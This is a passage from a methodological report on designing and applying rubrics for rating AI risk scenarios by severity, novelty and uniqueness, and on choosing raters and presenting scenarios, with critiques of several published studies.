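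The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has its own Harm Scale, which is somewhat less reliable. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports kappas of 0.51 for one version and 0.47 for its successor, rising to 0.58 among more experienced raters. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score. With the older version, respondents had trouble distinguishing "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm", probably because the first describes what staff did and the second how long the harm lasted, so both can be true of the same patient. With the newer version, they confused moderate harm with the levels on either side. The agency's patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet (2015), describes another study in which nurses using the agency's definitions also agreed relatively poorly.

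Training can raise these figures. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classified the same patient records and discussed their differences before they started work. They then reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity, and 1.0 a year later. However, there were only three pharmacists, and the researchers used the most experienced one as the standard. The other two may have learned that colleague's habits, which would improve reliability without improving validity.

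Raters of AI risks will probably agree with each other less than clinicians do. Clinicians use their scales to classify errors that have already happened, often with a known result, whereas a risk scenario usually doesn't specify the result. Untrained raters who reach a kappa of about 0.5 on severity have therefore done as well as many professionals do on an easier task.

### Asking for a distribution

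*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* let experts express the spread of outcomes directly. For each risk within their expertise, they distributed 100 percentage points over the five severity levels, according to what they expected in the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

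*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's project website, reports as its headline result that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

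These figures are less alarming than they look, because "catastrophic" includes slow losses as well as sudden disasters. One expert who discussed scams set the catastrophic level at $20 billion, presumably because $20 billion a year comes to $100 billion over five years. The experts were also AI risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and the researchers note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

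The distributions also reflect probability, not just how severe the harm would be if the risk occurred. An expert who thinks a risk probably won't occur puts most of the points on "negligible", so multiplying the answer by a separate likelihood score would count probability twice.

Researchers often reduce a distribution to its expected severity, which is each level multiplied by its probability, added up. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, illustrates this with a risk that has probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5:

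(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

The chart's other axis shows the probability of substantial harm or worse, which here is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%. Very different risks can have the same expected severity. The table shows this example (A) alongside two invented distributions (B and C). Its last column gives the expected financial loss, assuming that each outcome causes the minimum loss for its level in the Delphi rubric and that level 1 causes none.

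| Risk | Probability of levels 1 to 5 | Expected severity | Substantial or worse | Catastrophic | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 30, 15, 5% | 2.55 | 50% | 5% | $5 billion |
| B | 0, 45, 55, 0, 0% | 2.55 | 55% | 0% | $0.55 million |
| C | 60, 0, 0, 5, 35% | 2.55 | 40% | 35% | $35 billion |

Expected severity treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although it is many thousands of times larger in money. Using the probability of substantial harm or worse instead doesn't solve the problem, because it ranks C as the least worrying of the three. Expected severity therefore has to be reported with the probability of the top level.

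The study's own results contain a milder case. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both had an expected severity of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe were 16.6% and 21.5%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real, but the average would hide it even if it were. The five highest-ranked risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The scores may be this close partly because "minor" financial loss ends at $1 million. Almost any risk that affects the whole world for five years will cost more than that, which leaves experts with only three usable levels.

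Averaging experts' answers also hides their disagreement. The researchers found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so a study like this should publish the spread of individual answers as well as the mean.

### Dependence, lost skills and death

Some harms are hard to compare on a single scale. Death is permanent and easy to identify. The loss of a skill is gradual, and practice may reverse it. Dependence on a companion chatbot can feel pleasant while it takes time away from sleep or friends. Raters who put all three on one scale have to decide how many lost skills are as bad as one death, and they will probably do so without noticing.

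Wisakanto and colleagues give "over-dependency on the system in a group of notable size" as part of an example of level 2 harm, the same level as a plane crash. The comparison may be defensible, but it is a moral judgement, and nobody can check it without a clearer idea of how many people are dependent and how heavily they depend on the system.

Leaving such harms out of the rubric is no better. In the Delphi study, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may arise because all the experts answered the question about concerns, while only those with relevant expertise rated severity. But none of the ten areas of harm covers emotional dependence or lost skills, so experts who worried about these harms had no area to record them under. MIT also defines this risk broadly enough to include both emotional dependence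 and the misuse of AI in a medical emergency, so it is hard to judge the severity of either from a single score.

Separate scores avoid these hidden trade-offs and let readers apply their own values. They take raters more time, and anyone choosing between preventing dependence and preventing overdoses will still have to compare the two, but the separate scores let them do so openly.

### Recommended wording for severity

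For harms that strike people individually, raters see the same one-sentence scenario as for probability, and then this question:

> Suppose 1,000 adult users have taken medicine incorrectly because they misunderstood the chatbot's advice. Compare each user with how they would have been on the correct dose. How many would reach each level at their worst point in the following year? Your numbers must add up to 1,000. Ignore how often the mistake happens.

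The answer goes in the health column below. The other columns are for scenarios that lead to dependence or lost skills. For those, the question is reworded to match and covers a longer period if the harm develops slowly.

| Level | Health, physical or mental | Dependence | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No noticeable effect | Can stop using the AI easily | No noticeable loss |
| 2 | Symptoms that need no treatment | Feels distressed when it is unavailable | Slower without the AI |
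| 3 | Needs treatment outside hospital | Neglects sleep, work or relationships | Makes new mistakes without the AI |
| 4 | Needs a hospital stay or emergency care to survive | Cannot manage an ordinary day without it | Cannot do the task without the AI |
| 5 | Death | | |

The levels are comparable only within a column, so level 4 for skills isn't as bad as level 4 for health. A death that follows from dependence belongs in the health column. A second question covers duration: "Among the survivors who were harmed, how many would recover within a week, within a year, later than that, or never?"

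The researcher reports the median level, the number of people at level 4 or above and the number of deaths. For the invented figures, these are 1, 50 and 5. If there are too many scenarios to collect full distributions, raters can instead give one level for the typical user and one for the worst-affected of 100 users. For the same figures, the most likely answers are 1 and 4.

A separate question about magnitude ("If this happened once, how many people would it affect?") is necessary only when a single event harms many people, as a data leak does. For the medication scenario, the researcher can calculate magnitude by multiplying the rate from the probability question by the number of users.

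## Writing the scales for novelty and uniqueness

Novelty is how new or non-obvious a risk scenario is compared with a stated set of known risks. Uniqueness is how specific the scenario is to one use of AI rather than to AI in general. Neither measures how much a harm matters. Researchers score novelty because a generator that only repeats familiar risks adds little to what a team could write in an afternoon. They score uniqueness because risks common to all software don't help a developer decide what to change in a particular product.

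*Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022) points out that creativity researchers use "novelty", "originality" and "uniqueness" interchangeably. A rubric for AI risks has to distinguish novelty from uniqueness. A data breach at a griefbot company is neither new nor specific to griefbots. Imitating a dead person who never agreed to it is specific to griefbots, but ethicists have already written about it. A newly discovered flaw in a language model is new, but it affects every product built on that model.

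Uniqueness also depends on how detailed a scenario is. One of the leaders who reviewed griefbot risks for Fröhling and colleagues dismissed data breaches as too generic, then proposed adding a risk in which someone uses sensitive data about a death for blackmail. Both risks involve people getting personal data they shouldn't have, but only the second depends on what griefbots store. A low uniqueness score can be a reason to rewrite a scenario instead of discarding it.

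### New to whom

A scenario can be new to the rater, to the team assessing the system, to the published literature or to a database of incidents. Whether it counts as new often depends on which of these is used for comparison. The medication scenario might be new to a software developer and missing from the company's list of risks, even though pharmacists have discussed it in print.

The right reference set for judging novelty depends on the purpose. A team that wants to improve its assessment needs risks that are missing from its own list, even if others have already published them. A researcher who claims a generator found a new risk has to compare its output with the literature. Absence from an incident database is weak evidence of novelty, because many harms go unreported.

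Newness to the rater is the easiest kind of novelty to measure but the hardest to interpret because, as Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on how well the rater knows the use of AI and the practice of risk assessment. They required their experts to be at least moderately familiar with risk assessment, but not with griefbots. Only 14 of the 170 who scored the agents' risks worked in healthcare, so a risk familiar to bereavement counsellors could be new to most of the panel.

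The same paper makes two claims about novelty that seem to conflict because the reference set is unclear. The researchers write that agents can surface risks that nobody has categorised before, but they also warn that language models produce "reconfigurations of what has already been anticipated". Both could be true if the first claim is about published taxonomies and the second is about the models' training text. The experts' ratings can't settle either claim, because the experts compared the risks with their own memories.

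### Novelty in research on ideas

The novelty scales in AI risk studies come from research on brainstorming and creativity. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025) describes a common method in that field, in which experts rate ideas independently without specific scoring criteria. Dean, Hender and colleagues took a more structured approach in *Identifying Quality, Novel, and Creative Ideas* (2006). They examined 90 studies and concluded that the findings were persistently hard to compare because researchers defined the same words differently. Some called an idea creative if it was novel, while others also required it to be applicable and effective.

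Dean and colleagues proposed scoring four dimensions separately: novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. They divided each into two sub-dimensions, each with an ordinal scale anchored by clearly distinct descriptions. Statistical tests supported the division into four dimensions. The researchers report high agreement between raters, even when different raters applied the method to different problems.

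Zhou and colleagues cite Dean and colleagues as a source for their novelty scale, but they changed a lot. Their three-point scale combines creativity and non-obviousness in one question and runs from "mundane or checklist-like" to "imaginative and original", so the reliability that Dean and colleagues found can't be assumed for it. The earlier method was also for solutions to problems, where the need for an idea to work limits how novel it can be. For risk scenarios, plausibility has to set that limit.

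A risk can also be new but obvious. If a company released the first companion chatbot able to order medicines, nobody would yet have recorded it ordering the wrong one, but almost anyone could predict the mistake. *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (Simonton, 2012) contrasts the usual definition of creativity, which requires an idea to be new and useful, with Margaret Boden's, which also requires it to be surprising.

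### Three wordings and three scores

Fröhling and colleagues asked about novelty in three ways, which makes it possible to see how much the wording matters. They adapted the statements from Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's research on stories written with and without AI help. Experts rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the average scores for the agents' risks were as follows:

| Statement about the risk | Companion chatbot | Griefbot |
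|---|---|---|
| Novel: the rater has not heard of it before | 2.64 | 2.99 |
| Original: it is ingenious, imaginative or surprising | 2.94 | 3.24 |
| Rare: people don't think about it much | 2.79 | 3.08 |

Griefbot risks scored about 0.3 points higher than companion-chatbot risks on all three statements. But changing the word "novel" to "original" raised the score by nearly as much. Companion-chatbot risks scored 2.94 for "original" and griefbot risks scored 2.99 for "novel", so a researcher who treated the two words as equivalent could conclude that the two lists were about equally new. All the scores are close to 3, the neutral point, so even the griefbot scores are weak support for calling the risks novel.

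Wording also affects the comparison between agents and people. The paper's appendix gives slightly different averages for the agents' griefbot risks, alongside those for risks that people wrote without AI:

| Statement | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 2.95 | 2.78 |
| Original | 3.26 | 2.71 |
| Rare | 3.06 | 2.97 |

Only the difference in originality is clear, since the other two are small enough to be due to chance. Style may explain part of the result. One of the agents' risks was that "legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity collapse", while one person wrote "Loneliness / vicious cycle". A rater could find the first more imaginative without learning anything new from it.

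For the AI toy, risks that people wrote without AI scored slightly higher than the agents' risks on all three statements, though again the differences could be due to chance. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's main text, which gives averages of 1 to 2.3 for the novelty and originality of human-written risks across most uses. In the appendix tables, which cover the experts' ratings for three of the four uses, no such average is below 2.71. The lower figures may come from the seven domain leaders' ratings. Until the researchers explain the difference, it is safer to rely on the tables.

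The rubric defines uniqueness as whether risks are distinct from one another, but raters judged whether "the risk is present only in this specific AI use". Three rewordings of one griefbot risk would score well on the uniqueness question despite not being distinct from one another. The word "only" is also very strict, because a rater who agrees must rule out every other use of AI.

Even so, risks that people wrote without AI averaged 3.54 for both the AI toy and the Death App, while the agents' risks averaged 3.02 and 2.87. There was little difference for griefbots. The agents' risks may have scored lower because they were less specific. People working on the Death App wrote about "lawsuits from failed death-ordering attempts", while the agents produced "social instability hampers economic activity", which could follow from almost anything.

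### A top score for a familiar harm

The highest novelty score that Zhou and colleagues report for an individual risk, 5 out of 5, went to "developing an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot", which came from an agent in the role of a parent. But they note that earlier literature documents this harm, and Fröhling and colleagues use over-reliance on companion chatbots as an example of a well-documented risk.

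The harm wasn't new to the people in the study either. The practitioners' own list of risks includes social alienation caused by over-reliance on the chatbot. Some young chatbot users in a second experiment said they had already experienced over-reliance on technology.

The design of the evaluation makes it even harder to treat the score as evidence of a discovery. Zhou and colleagues matched their system's output to 244 risks from practitioners' workshops and evaluated only the risks that matched. At least one practitioner had therefore already thought of every risk that received a score. Their description of the method also suggests that raters scored the practitioners' versions and that each agent's risk was given the score of its match, in which case the 5 was a rating of a sentence that a person wrote.

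The score makes more sense given that the raters were asked whether the risk was imaginative or like an item on a checklist, not whether anyone had described it before. Over-reliance looks imaginative beside "incompatibility with existing infrastructure", which scored 1, or crashes caused by heavy use, which scored 2. A high score may therefore show that a risk would be missing from an engineer's usual checklist. That is useful to an engineering team, but it isn't evidence that the risk was unknown.

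Such scores look more precise than they are because they come from a three-point scale. Zhou and colleagues converted all their scales to five points. If they did this in the usual way, 1 stayed at 1, 2 became 3, and 3 became 5. A score of 5 then means only that all or nearly all raters chose the top of three categories. The scale cannot distinguish a risk that is unusual for a checklist from one that nobody has ever described. No single rater could have given the medication scenario's 4, so it must be an average, perhaps of raters split between the middle and top categories.

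The conversion also doubles every difference. The system's best novelty average was 3.48, compared with 2.98 for agents outside any network. On the original scale, those scores would be 2.24 and 1.99, a gap of a quarter of a point. One rater in four moving up by one category would produce the same gap.

### Agreement between raters

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fröhling and colleagues report how closely their raters agreed on novelty. The agreement that Dean and colleagues found suggests detailed anchors would help.

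Raters can also agree on a wrong score. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) report in *Idea evaluation* that people tend to underestimate the originality of truly novel ideas. A panel could therefore give a familiar harm the top score and an unprecedented one a middling score. Adding raters wouldn't correct this, because they would probably share the tendency.

### Computed novelty

A computer can compare a scenario with a reference set directly. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The novelty of a scenario is then:

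novelty = 1 − (similarity to the closest known risk)

Fröhling and colleagues calculated similarities when they removed duplicates from the agents' risks. They published the three closest pairs from one run:

| Pair of risks | Similarity | Same risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Social support networks weaken / Traditional social support networks weaken globally | 0.88 | Yes |
| Social communication abilities weaken across populations / Interpersonal communication abilities weaken at scale | 0.75 | Yes |
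| Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems / Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally | 0.68 | No |

If the first risk in each pair were already known, the second would have a novelty of 0.12, 0.25 or 0.32. The rewording in the middle row and the different risk in the bottom row are only 0.07 apart. Three pairs are too few to set a cut-off, but they show how small the gap between a rewording and a different risk can be.

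Embeddings also measure similarity of subject more readily than similarity of cause. A scenario in which a user misreads sound advice about a medicine would probably be placed close to one in which a chatbot gives unsound advice, although the two need different remedies. A nonsensical scenario, such as griefbots changing the tides, would get an excellent score because it would be far from every known risk.

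Another way to rate novelty is to match each scenario against a repository, such as the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from earlier taxonomies. The result depends on how closely an entry has to match. Hardly any risk from companion chatbots is new if a broad category such as "overreliance and unsafe use" counts as a match, but almost all of them are new if only a near-identical sentence counts.

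Zhou and colleagues combined the two methods. For each of the practitioners' 244 risks, they used embeddings to select the five most similar risks from the system, then decided by hand which pairs matched. They found a match for 108 of the practitioners' risks, or 44%. This approach is sensible because people still judge the meaning but have far fewer pairs to compare.

It is less clear how well any computed score tracks human opinion. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* notes that language models can predict people's creativity ratings with impressive accuracy, but that little is known about how they do it. This is evidence about models as raters, not about embedding distance. A computed score could also disagree with human ratings because it is more accurate. For example, a scenario about over-reliance would correctly score low on novelty against any good repository,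 even if human raters found it novel.

### Novelty and plausibility

The easiest way to make a risk more novel is to make it less believable. A generator rewarded only for novelty will therefore drift towards implausible scenarios, such as griefbots that change the tides. Rewarding only plausibility will produce familiar risks such as data breaches.

The published scores show less of this conflict than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues found that novelty had a weak positive correlation with plausibility and a slight negative one with likelihood. The positive correlation may come from their design, because they evaluated only risks that practitioners had also thought of, which would exclude most of the far-fetched ones. The negative correlation is easier to explain, since people have usually heard of harms that happen often. In the griefbot study, the agents' risks scored higher than people's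 for both originality and plausibility.

Novelty and plausibility conflict more when plausibility requires evidence. On the plausibility scale recommended earlier, a 5 requires a documented case, so a risk that is new to the literature can't score a 5. Adding the two scores would therefore count the same lack of evidence both for and against a scenario. It is better to filter by plausibility first, removing scenarios that score 1 or 2, and to score novelty only for the rest.

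### Recommended procedure

Novelty is easier to score by searching for similar scenarios than by asking raters for an impression. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* (Kershaw, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2019) offers a model, using a decision tree to guide the assessment of originality. For AI risks, the researcher collects the team's existing list, a public repository and an incident database, and records the date of each. The researcher then uses embeddings to select the five entries from each source that are closest to the scenario.

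Two people who know the field decide whether any entry describes the same harm, with the same cause, to the same kind of person. If none does, they spend 15 minutes searching the literature. The scenario gets the first score in this table that applies:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The team's own list includes it |
| 2 | The repository or incident database includes it |
| 3 | Another published source describes it |
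| 4 | Published sources describe the cause and the harm separately, but do not connect them |
| 5 | The search finds none of these |

Over-reliance scores 1 for a team that starts with the practitioners' list. The medication scenario scores 3 if it is missing from the team's list and both databases but a pharmacy journal describes it. A 5 means only that two people searched and found nothing, so a specialist should check every scenario rated 5 before anyone calls it a discovery.

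Non-obviousness needs a separate measure. The researcher can ask several groups to list risks from scratch and count how many groups think of a given risk, rather than asking raters whether it is imaginative. The count is rough when there are few groups. If one group in ten would think of a risk, the chance that eight groups all miss it is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

For uniqueness, raters imagine the same scenario with other systems:

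> Replace the companion chatbot with each of these in turn: a general-purpose assistant, a customer-service chatbot, an AI toy and a griefbot. For how many of them would this harm be much less likely?

The answer, from 0 to 4, is the score. A data breach would probably get 0. The medication scenario might get 2, because people are unlikely to ask a toy or a customer-service chatbot about their tablets. The choice of systems affects the scores, so the researcher should publish both. The researcher should also remove duplicate scenarios before rating begins.

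## Choosing raters and presenting the scenarios

Even a well-written rubric gives misleading scores if the wrong people use it or if raters see the scenarios under unequal conditions. Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model or a staff workshop writes better risk scenarios for its companion chatbot. The model's list is long, polished and repetitive, while the workshop's is a page of short notes. If raters receive both lists as they are, their scores will partly reflect polish and repetition.

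### Preparing the scenarios

The first step is to remove duplicates, because each repeat counts the same idea again in its generator's average. Fröhling and colleagues told a model to remove only items with exactly the same meaning. This is a narrow test, and their griefbot list still has three entries about mental health systems facing too much demand. Leftover duplicates appear in the data as clusters of similar texts with similar scores. If two generators produce the same risk, raters should score it once and the researcher should credit the score to both.

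Raters rarely have time to rate every scenario, so the researcher next draws a random sample with a fixed number of scenarios from each generator or topic. La Malfa and colleagues drew ten of the roughly 70 scenarios for each of ten jobs and had people in those jobs rate them. The 45 workers produced 450 evaluations, but these cover only 100 distinct scenarios, about 1% of the full set.

A sample that isn't chosen at random may be better than the rest of the list. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which describes a system that writes test scenarios for AI agents, had two people review 160 of 960 scenarios. The researchers took ten scenarios from each of 16 types of risk, chosen by their order after filtering. If the generator's later scenarios were weaker, the review would overstate the quality of the other 800. One warning sign is a sample that differs from the remaining scenarios in length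 or subject.

Zhou and colleagues introduced a different bias by scoring only risks that matched something practitioners had already written, so a generator could add any number of nonsensical risks to its list without lowering its average score.

The next step is to match the scenarios in length and style. Govers and colleagues limited their AI assistant to 10 to 15 words per entry after feedback that its text was too long compared with the participants' own. Fröhling and colleagues left a large difference between the agents' entries and people's. Their prompt told the agents to state consequences as present certainties, so the agents wrote that traditional mourning rituals "lose legal and cultural recognition", and each entry also named a large impact. People wrote entries such as "Sales could go down". A rater might think the agents' entries more likely because they sound more certain.

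The mismatch shows in how strongly the experts agreed that they would need to understand many aspects of a risk before engaging with it. For the AI toy, their average agreement was 3.60 for the agents' risks and 2.54 for risks people wrote without AI, the largest gap on any scale in that comparison.

To avoid this, an editor can rewrite every scenario to one template that names the harm, its cause and the people it affects. The editor should use only what the original contains. If a workshop note doesn't mention a cause, adding one would improve the scenario that raters are supposed to judge.

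### Running the ratings

Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a scenario, because those who distrust AI may mark its work down and enthusiasts may mark it up. La Malfa and colleagues took a similar precaution when they asked workers to compare the researchers' classification of risks with two others. They labelled the three "Framework 1", "Framework 2" and "Framework 3", and showed them in random order. Style can still reveal the author, so the researcher should ask raters at the end to guess the source of a few scenarios. If they guess better than chance, a difference in ratings between generators may reflect attitudes to AI.

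Each rater should also see the scenarios in a different random order. In a fixed order, the medication scenario might always follow a story about mass deaths and seem mild by comparison, and raters would always be most tired when they scored the same last few scenarios. If average scores drift from the first card to the last when the order is random, that suggests fatigue or changing standards, whereas in a fixed order the drift could come from the scenarios themselves.

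Attention checks catch raters who click without reading. Careless answers make good and bad scenarios look alike, and raters who give them often finish very quickly or choose the same answer on every scale. Fröhling and colleagues used two cards that told experts to choose "strongly disagree" for one statement, and they discarded the data of anyone who didn't.

Comprehension checks test whether raters understand the question, but a badly chosen one removes people for their opinions. Fröhling and colleagues showed each expert a risk that the researchers had classified as systemic (able to affect society widely) and kept only the experts who agreed. This tends to raise the share of risks that the panel calls systemic, because the check passes anyone who calls every risk systemic but might exclude a careful rater with a stricter standard. Govers and colleagues had raters pick out impacts unrelated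 to the AI system, which at least requires them to reject something. A fair check includes both an example that clearly fits the definition and one that clearly does not.

Researchers should pilot the questions with a small group before the full study to find any that people interpret differently. Scores for an ambiguous question may form two separate clusters, for example if half the raters judge the worst outcome and half judge the typical one.

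The last step is to set the load per rater. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, contains a useful calculation. The plan is to collect 600 responses from each of 12 models and have two people judge each response, at 25 judgments an hour:

600 × 12 × 2 ÷ 25 = 576 hours

Under the protocol, researchers set the rating budget before finalising the test items, then cut the number of items to fit it. A researcher who finalises the items first may end up with too few raters, each rushing through too many scenarios. Rushing shows in answers that get faster and more uniform towards the end.

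A fixed budget also forces a choice between more scenarios and more raters for each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined this trade-off for statistical comparisons. When the analysis took account of each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. Few studies of risk scenarios could afford that many raters, but the result suggests using more raters per scenario than an analysis that ignores their habits would recommend. A rater who is strict about one scenario tends to be strict about others, so ten scores from one person contain less information than ten scores from ten people.

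### A worked case

Fröhling and colleagues followed most of these steps and published enough detail to show what went wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed existing criteria for judging ideas, scenarios and systems, and proposed eight dimensions for the rubric. The team merged these and dropped any that raters couldn't apply consistently to both agent-written and human-written risks. The remaining dimensions were specificity, novelty, usability, actionability and diversity. They turned the first four into ten statements for raters to agree or disagree with, and used a language model to assess diversity by sorting the risks into categories.

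They then piloted the rubric with 20 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, who rated 25 risks from both sources and commented on the wording. Using both sources was sensible, because a question that suits an agent's long sentence may not suit a two-word note. But two statements are still swapped in the published rubric. The one about whether the risk plausibly follows from the AI use appears under "connectivity", and the one about a clear connection appears under "plausibility". Anyone comparing these scores with another study's should go by the statements rather than the labels.

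For the human-written risks, 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople each filled in a Futures Wheel online. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask an AI for help. Three groups of raters then scored the risks on cards that showed the risk, its potential impact, the AI use and a definition of systemic risk. Each card had 13 questions, covering likelihood, severity, whether the risk was systemic and the ten statements. An expert with 14 cards gave about 180 answers.

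| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 170 experts | 120 other experts | 7 domain leaders |
| Risks | 110 written by agents | 89 written by people | 85 written by agents, plus human-written risks |
| Completed cards | 2,331 | 1,030 | Not reported |
| Cards per risk | 21.2 | 11.6 | |
| Cards per rater | 13.7 | 8.6 | |

The paper reports 103 agent-written risks for Study 1 in its introduction but 110 in its methods section. In the appendix, the breakdown by category adds up to 110, and 103 is the number of risks that the experts judged systemic. Each risk therefore received about 21 ratings on average (2,331 ÷ 110). The researchers also write that they initially recruited ten evaluators for each risk, which can't be right for the whole panel but might be the number for each profession.

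The paper states that each of the 120 experts in Study 2 rated at least 14 risks, which would make at least 1,680 completed cards, but there were only 1,030. The appendix lists 121 risks that participants wrote, and the researchers don't explain why the experts rated only 89 of them. They also don't explain how they chose the agents' risks from the 30 runs for each AI use. An average griefbot run produced 47 distinct risks, but the experts rated 32.

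Neither the paper nor its appendices report how well raters agreed on any of the 13 questions. They give agreement figures only for two sorting tasks. In one, three of the researchers and several models sorted consequences into risks and benefits. In the other, one researcher and a model sorted 25 risks into categories such as social and legal.

### Separate panels for agents and people

Different experts rated the two lists, so the difference in scores may partly reflect differences between the panels. Developers made up 27% of the first panel and 19% of the second, while healthcare professionals made up 8% and 13%. The human-written risks also got about half as many ratings each, which makes their individual averages less precise.

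Using separate panels can also hide real differences, because people often judge an item against the others they have just seen. An expert who has read a dozen agent-written risks about collapsing institutions may score a moderate one as mild, while an expert who has read only short personal worries may score the same risk as severe. The researchers hid the source from both panels, but this doesn't solve the problem because each panel still saw only one kind of risk.

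The lists could have been mixed using the same 3,361 completed cards. Each of the 290 experts could have rated about six risks of each kind, and every risk would have received about 17 ratings. A strict expert would then have lowered the scores of both lists equally.

The seven leaders rated both the human-written and the agent-generated risks, and they may have disagreed with the experts about which were more severe. The paper's main text says evaluators judged the human-written risks to be more severe. But in the appendix tables, which contain the experts' ratings, the agents' risks have higher average severity for all three uses where the two are compared. If the main text describes the leaders' scores, the choice of raters changed which kind of risk was rated more severe.

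### Why experts and leaders disagreed

In the paper's headline figures, experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic and leaders judged about 75% systemic. The gap between the groups looks large, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 93% is a share of risks, and it appears to count a risk as systemic if most of its raters called it that. This hides dissent, since every risk would count as systemic even if only 78% of experts called each one systemic.

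The table covers the three uses that the leaders reviewed.

| AI use | Risks systemic by the experts' combined verdict | Single expert votes for "systemic" | Each leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 100% | 86% | 70%, 78% |
| Griefbot | 97% | 78% | 53%, 72%, 78% |
| Death App | 92% | 78% | 58%, 92% |

The experts' votes average 81% across the three uses and the leaders' shares average 72%, so the gap is about nine points instead of 18. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers set up the tasks. The experts had all passed a check that favoured people who say "systemic", while the researchers told the leaders to set aside risks that were unclear, badly phrased or not systemic.

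The leaders rejected risks as too generic, wrongly blamed on the technology, too vague, too individual or more like a benefit. Some of these judgements require more specialist knowledge than others. A careful editor could have removed vague entries such as "changes in family values", and apparent benefits such as the expansion of international health services, before anyone rated them. Judging causes and scale takes more knowledge of the technology and its users. One leader doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion", and another doubted that family conflicts over assisted dying would necessarily disrupt society. Specialists should spend their time on such questions. They can also identify missing risks, which ratings of the existing list cannot reveal. The leaders proposed 19 further risks, including that a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so that no adult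 who could help would hear of it.

Four of the seven "domain leaders" were PhD candidates, so the term is generous. Most had studied closely related subjects, such as grief technology or AI in palliative care. But the researchers found the first two through a mailing list at their own organisation, and those two referred the others, so the seven may have similar outlooks. Only two or three leaders reviewed each use, so one person can change the result considerably. For example, one of the Death App's two reviewers called 58% of its risks systemic, and the other called 92%.

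### How raters' backgrounds affect harm ratings

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people from Prolific rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). People who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more gave higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. Race, religion and income didn't predict ratings on their own, but they might have mattered in combination with other traits.

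These effects were small. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits, while the content of the requests explained 27%. If a single yes-or-no trait, shared by half of all raters, accounted for the whole 2%, the average rating from a panel in which everyone had that trait would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations from that of a panel in which no one did.

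For comparison, the agents' risks in the study by Fröhling and colleagues scored 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations higher on severity than the risks people wrote without AI. The study's panels were far less lopsided, so demographics alone probably don't explain that difference. But a researcher who recruited one panel from a hospital and another from a software company could create a gap of this size even if the lists of risks did not differ.

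Studies of AI-generated images have found similarly modest gaps. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest gap was between Black and White raters, at 0.57. When the question was about harm to others instead of the rater, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Risk rubrics usually ask about harm to other people, so their demographic gaps may be closer to these lower figures.

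Differences between groups can look much larger for a single item. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) gives the example of an image generated from the words "A person with schizophrenia". Young South Asian men rated it mostly not harmful, while young Latina women rated it completely harmful. But another image in the same dataset had only 25 raters, so each of these narrow groups may have contained just one or two people. With groups that small, it's impossible to tell whether a rating reflects the group's views or one person's.

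One explanation for the gaps is that raters are more sensitive to harms that affect people like them. *Just a strange pic* (2025) suggests this is one reason women and non-White raters gave different patterns of scores, since some categories of harmful image depicted women and non-White people more often. If so, a panel matched to the national population by age and sex may still miss the people most affected by a harm, such as people who take several medicines and ask a chatbot about them in the medication scenario.

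### Crowd workers, specialists and people exposed to the harm

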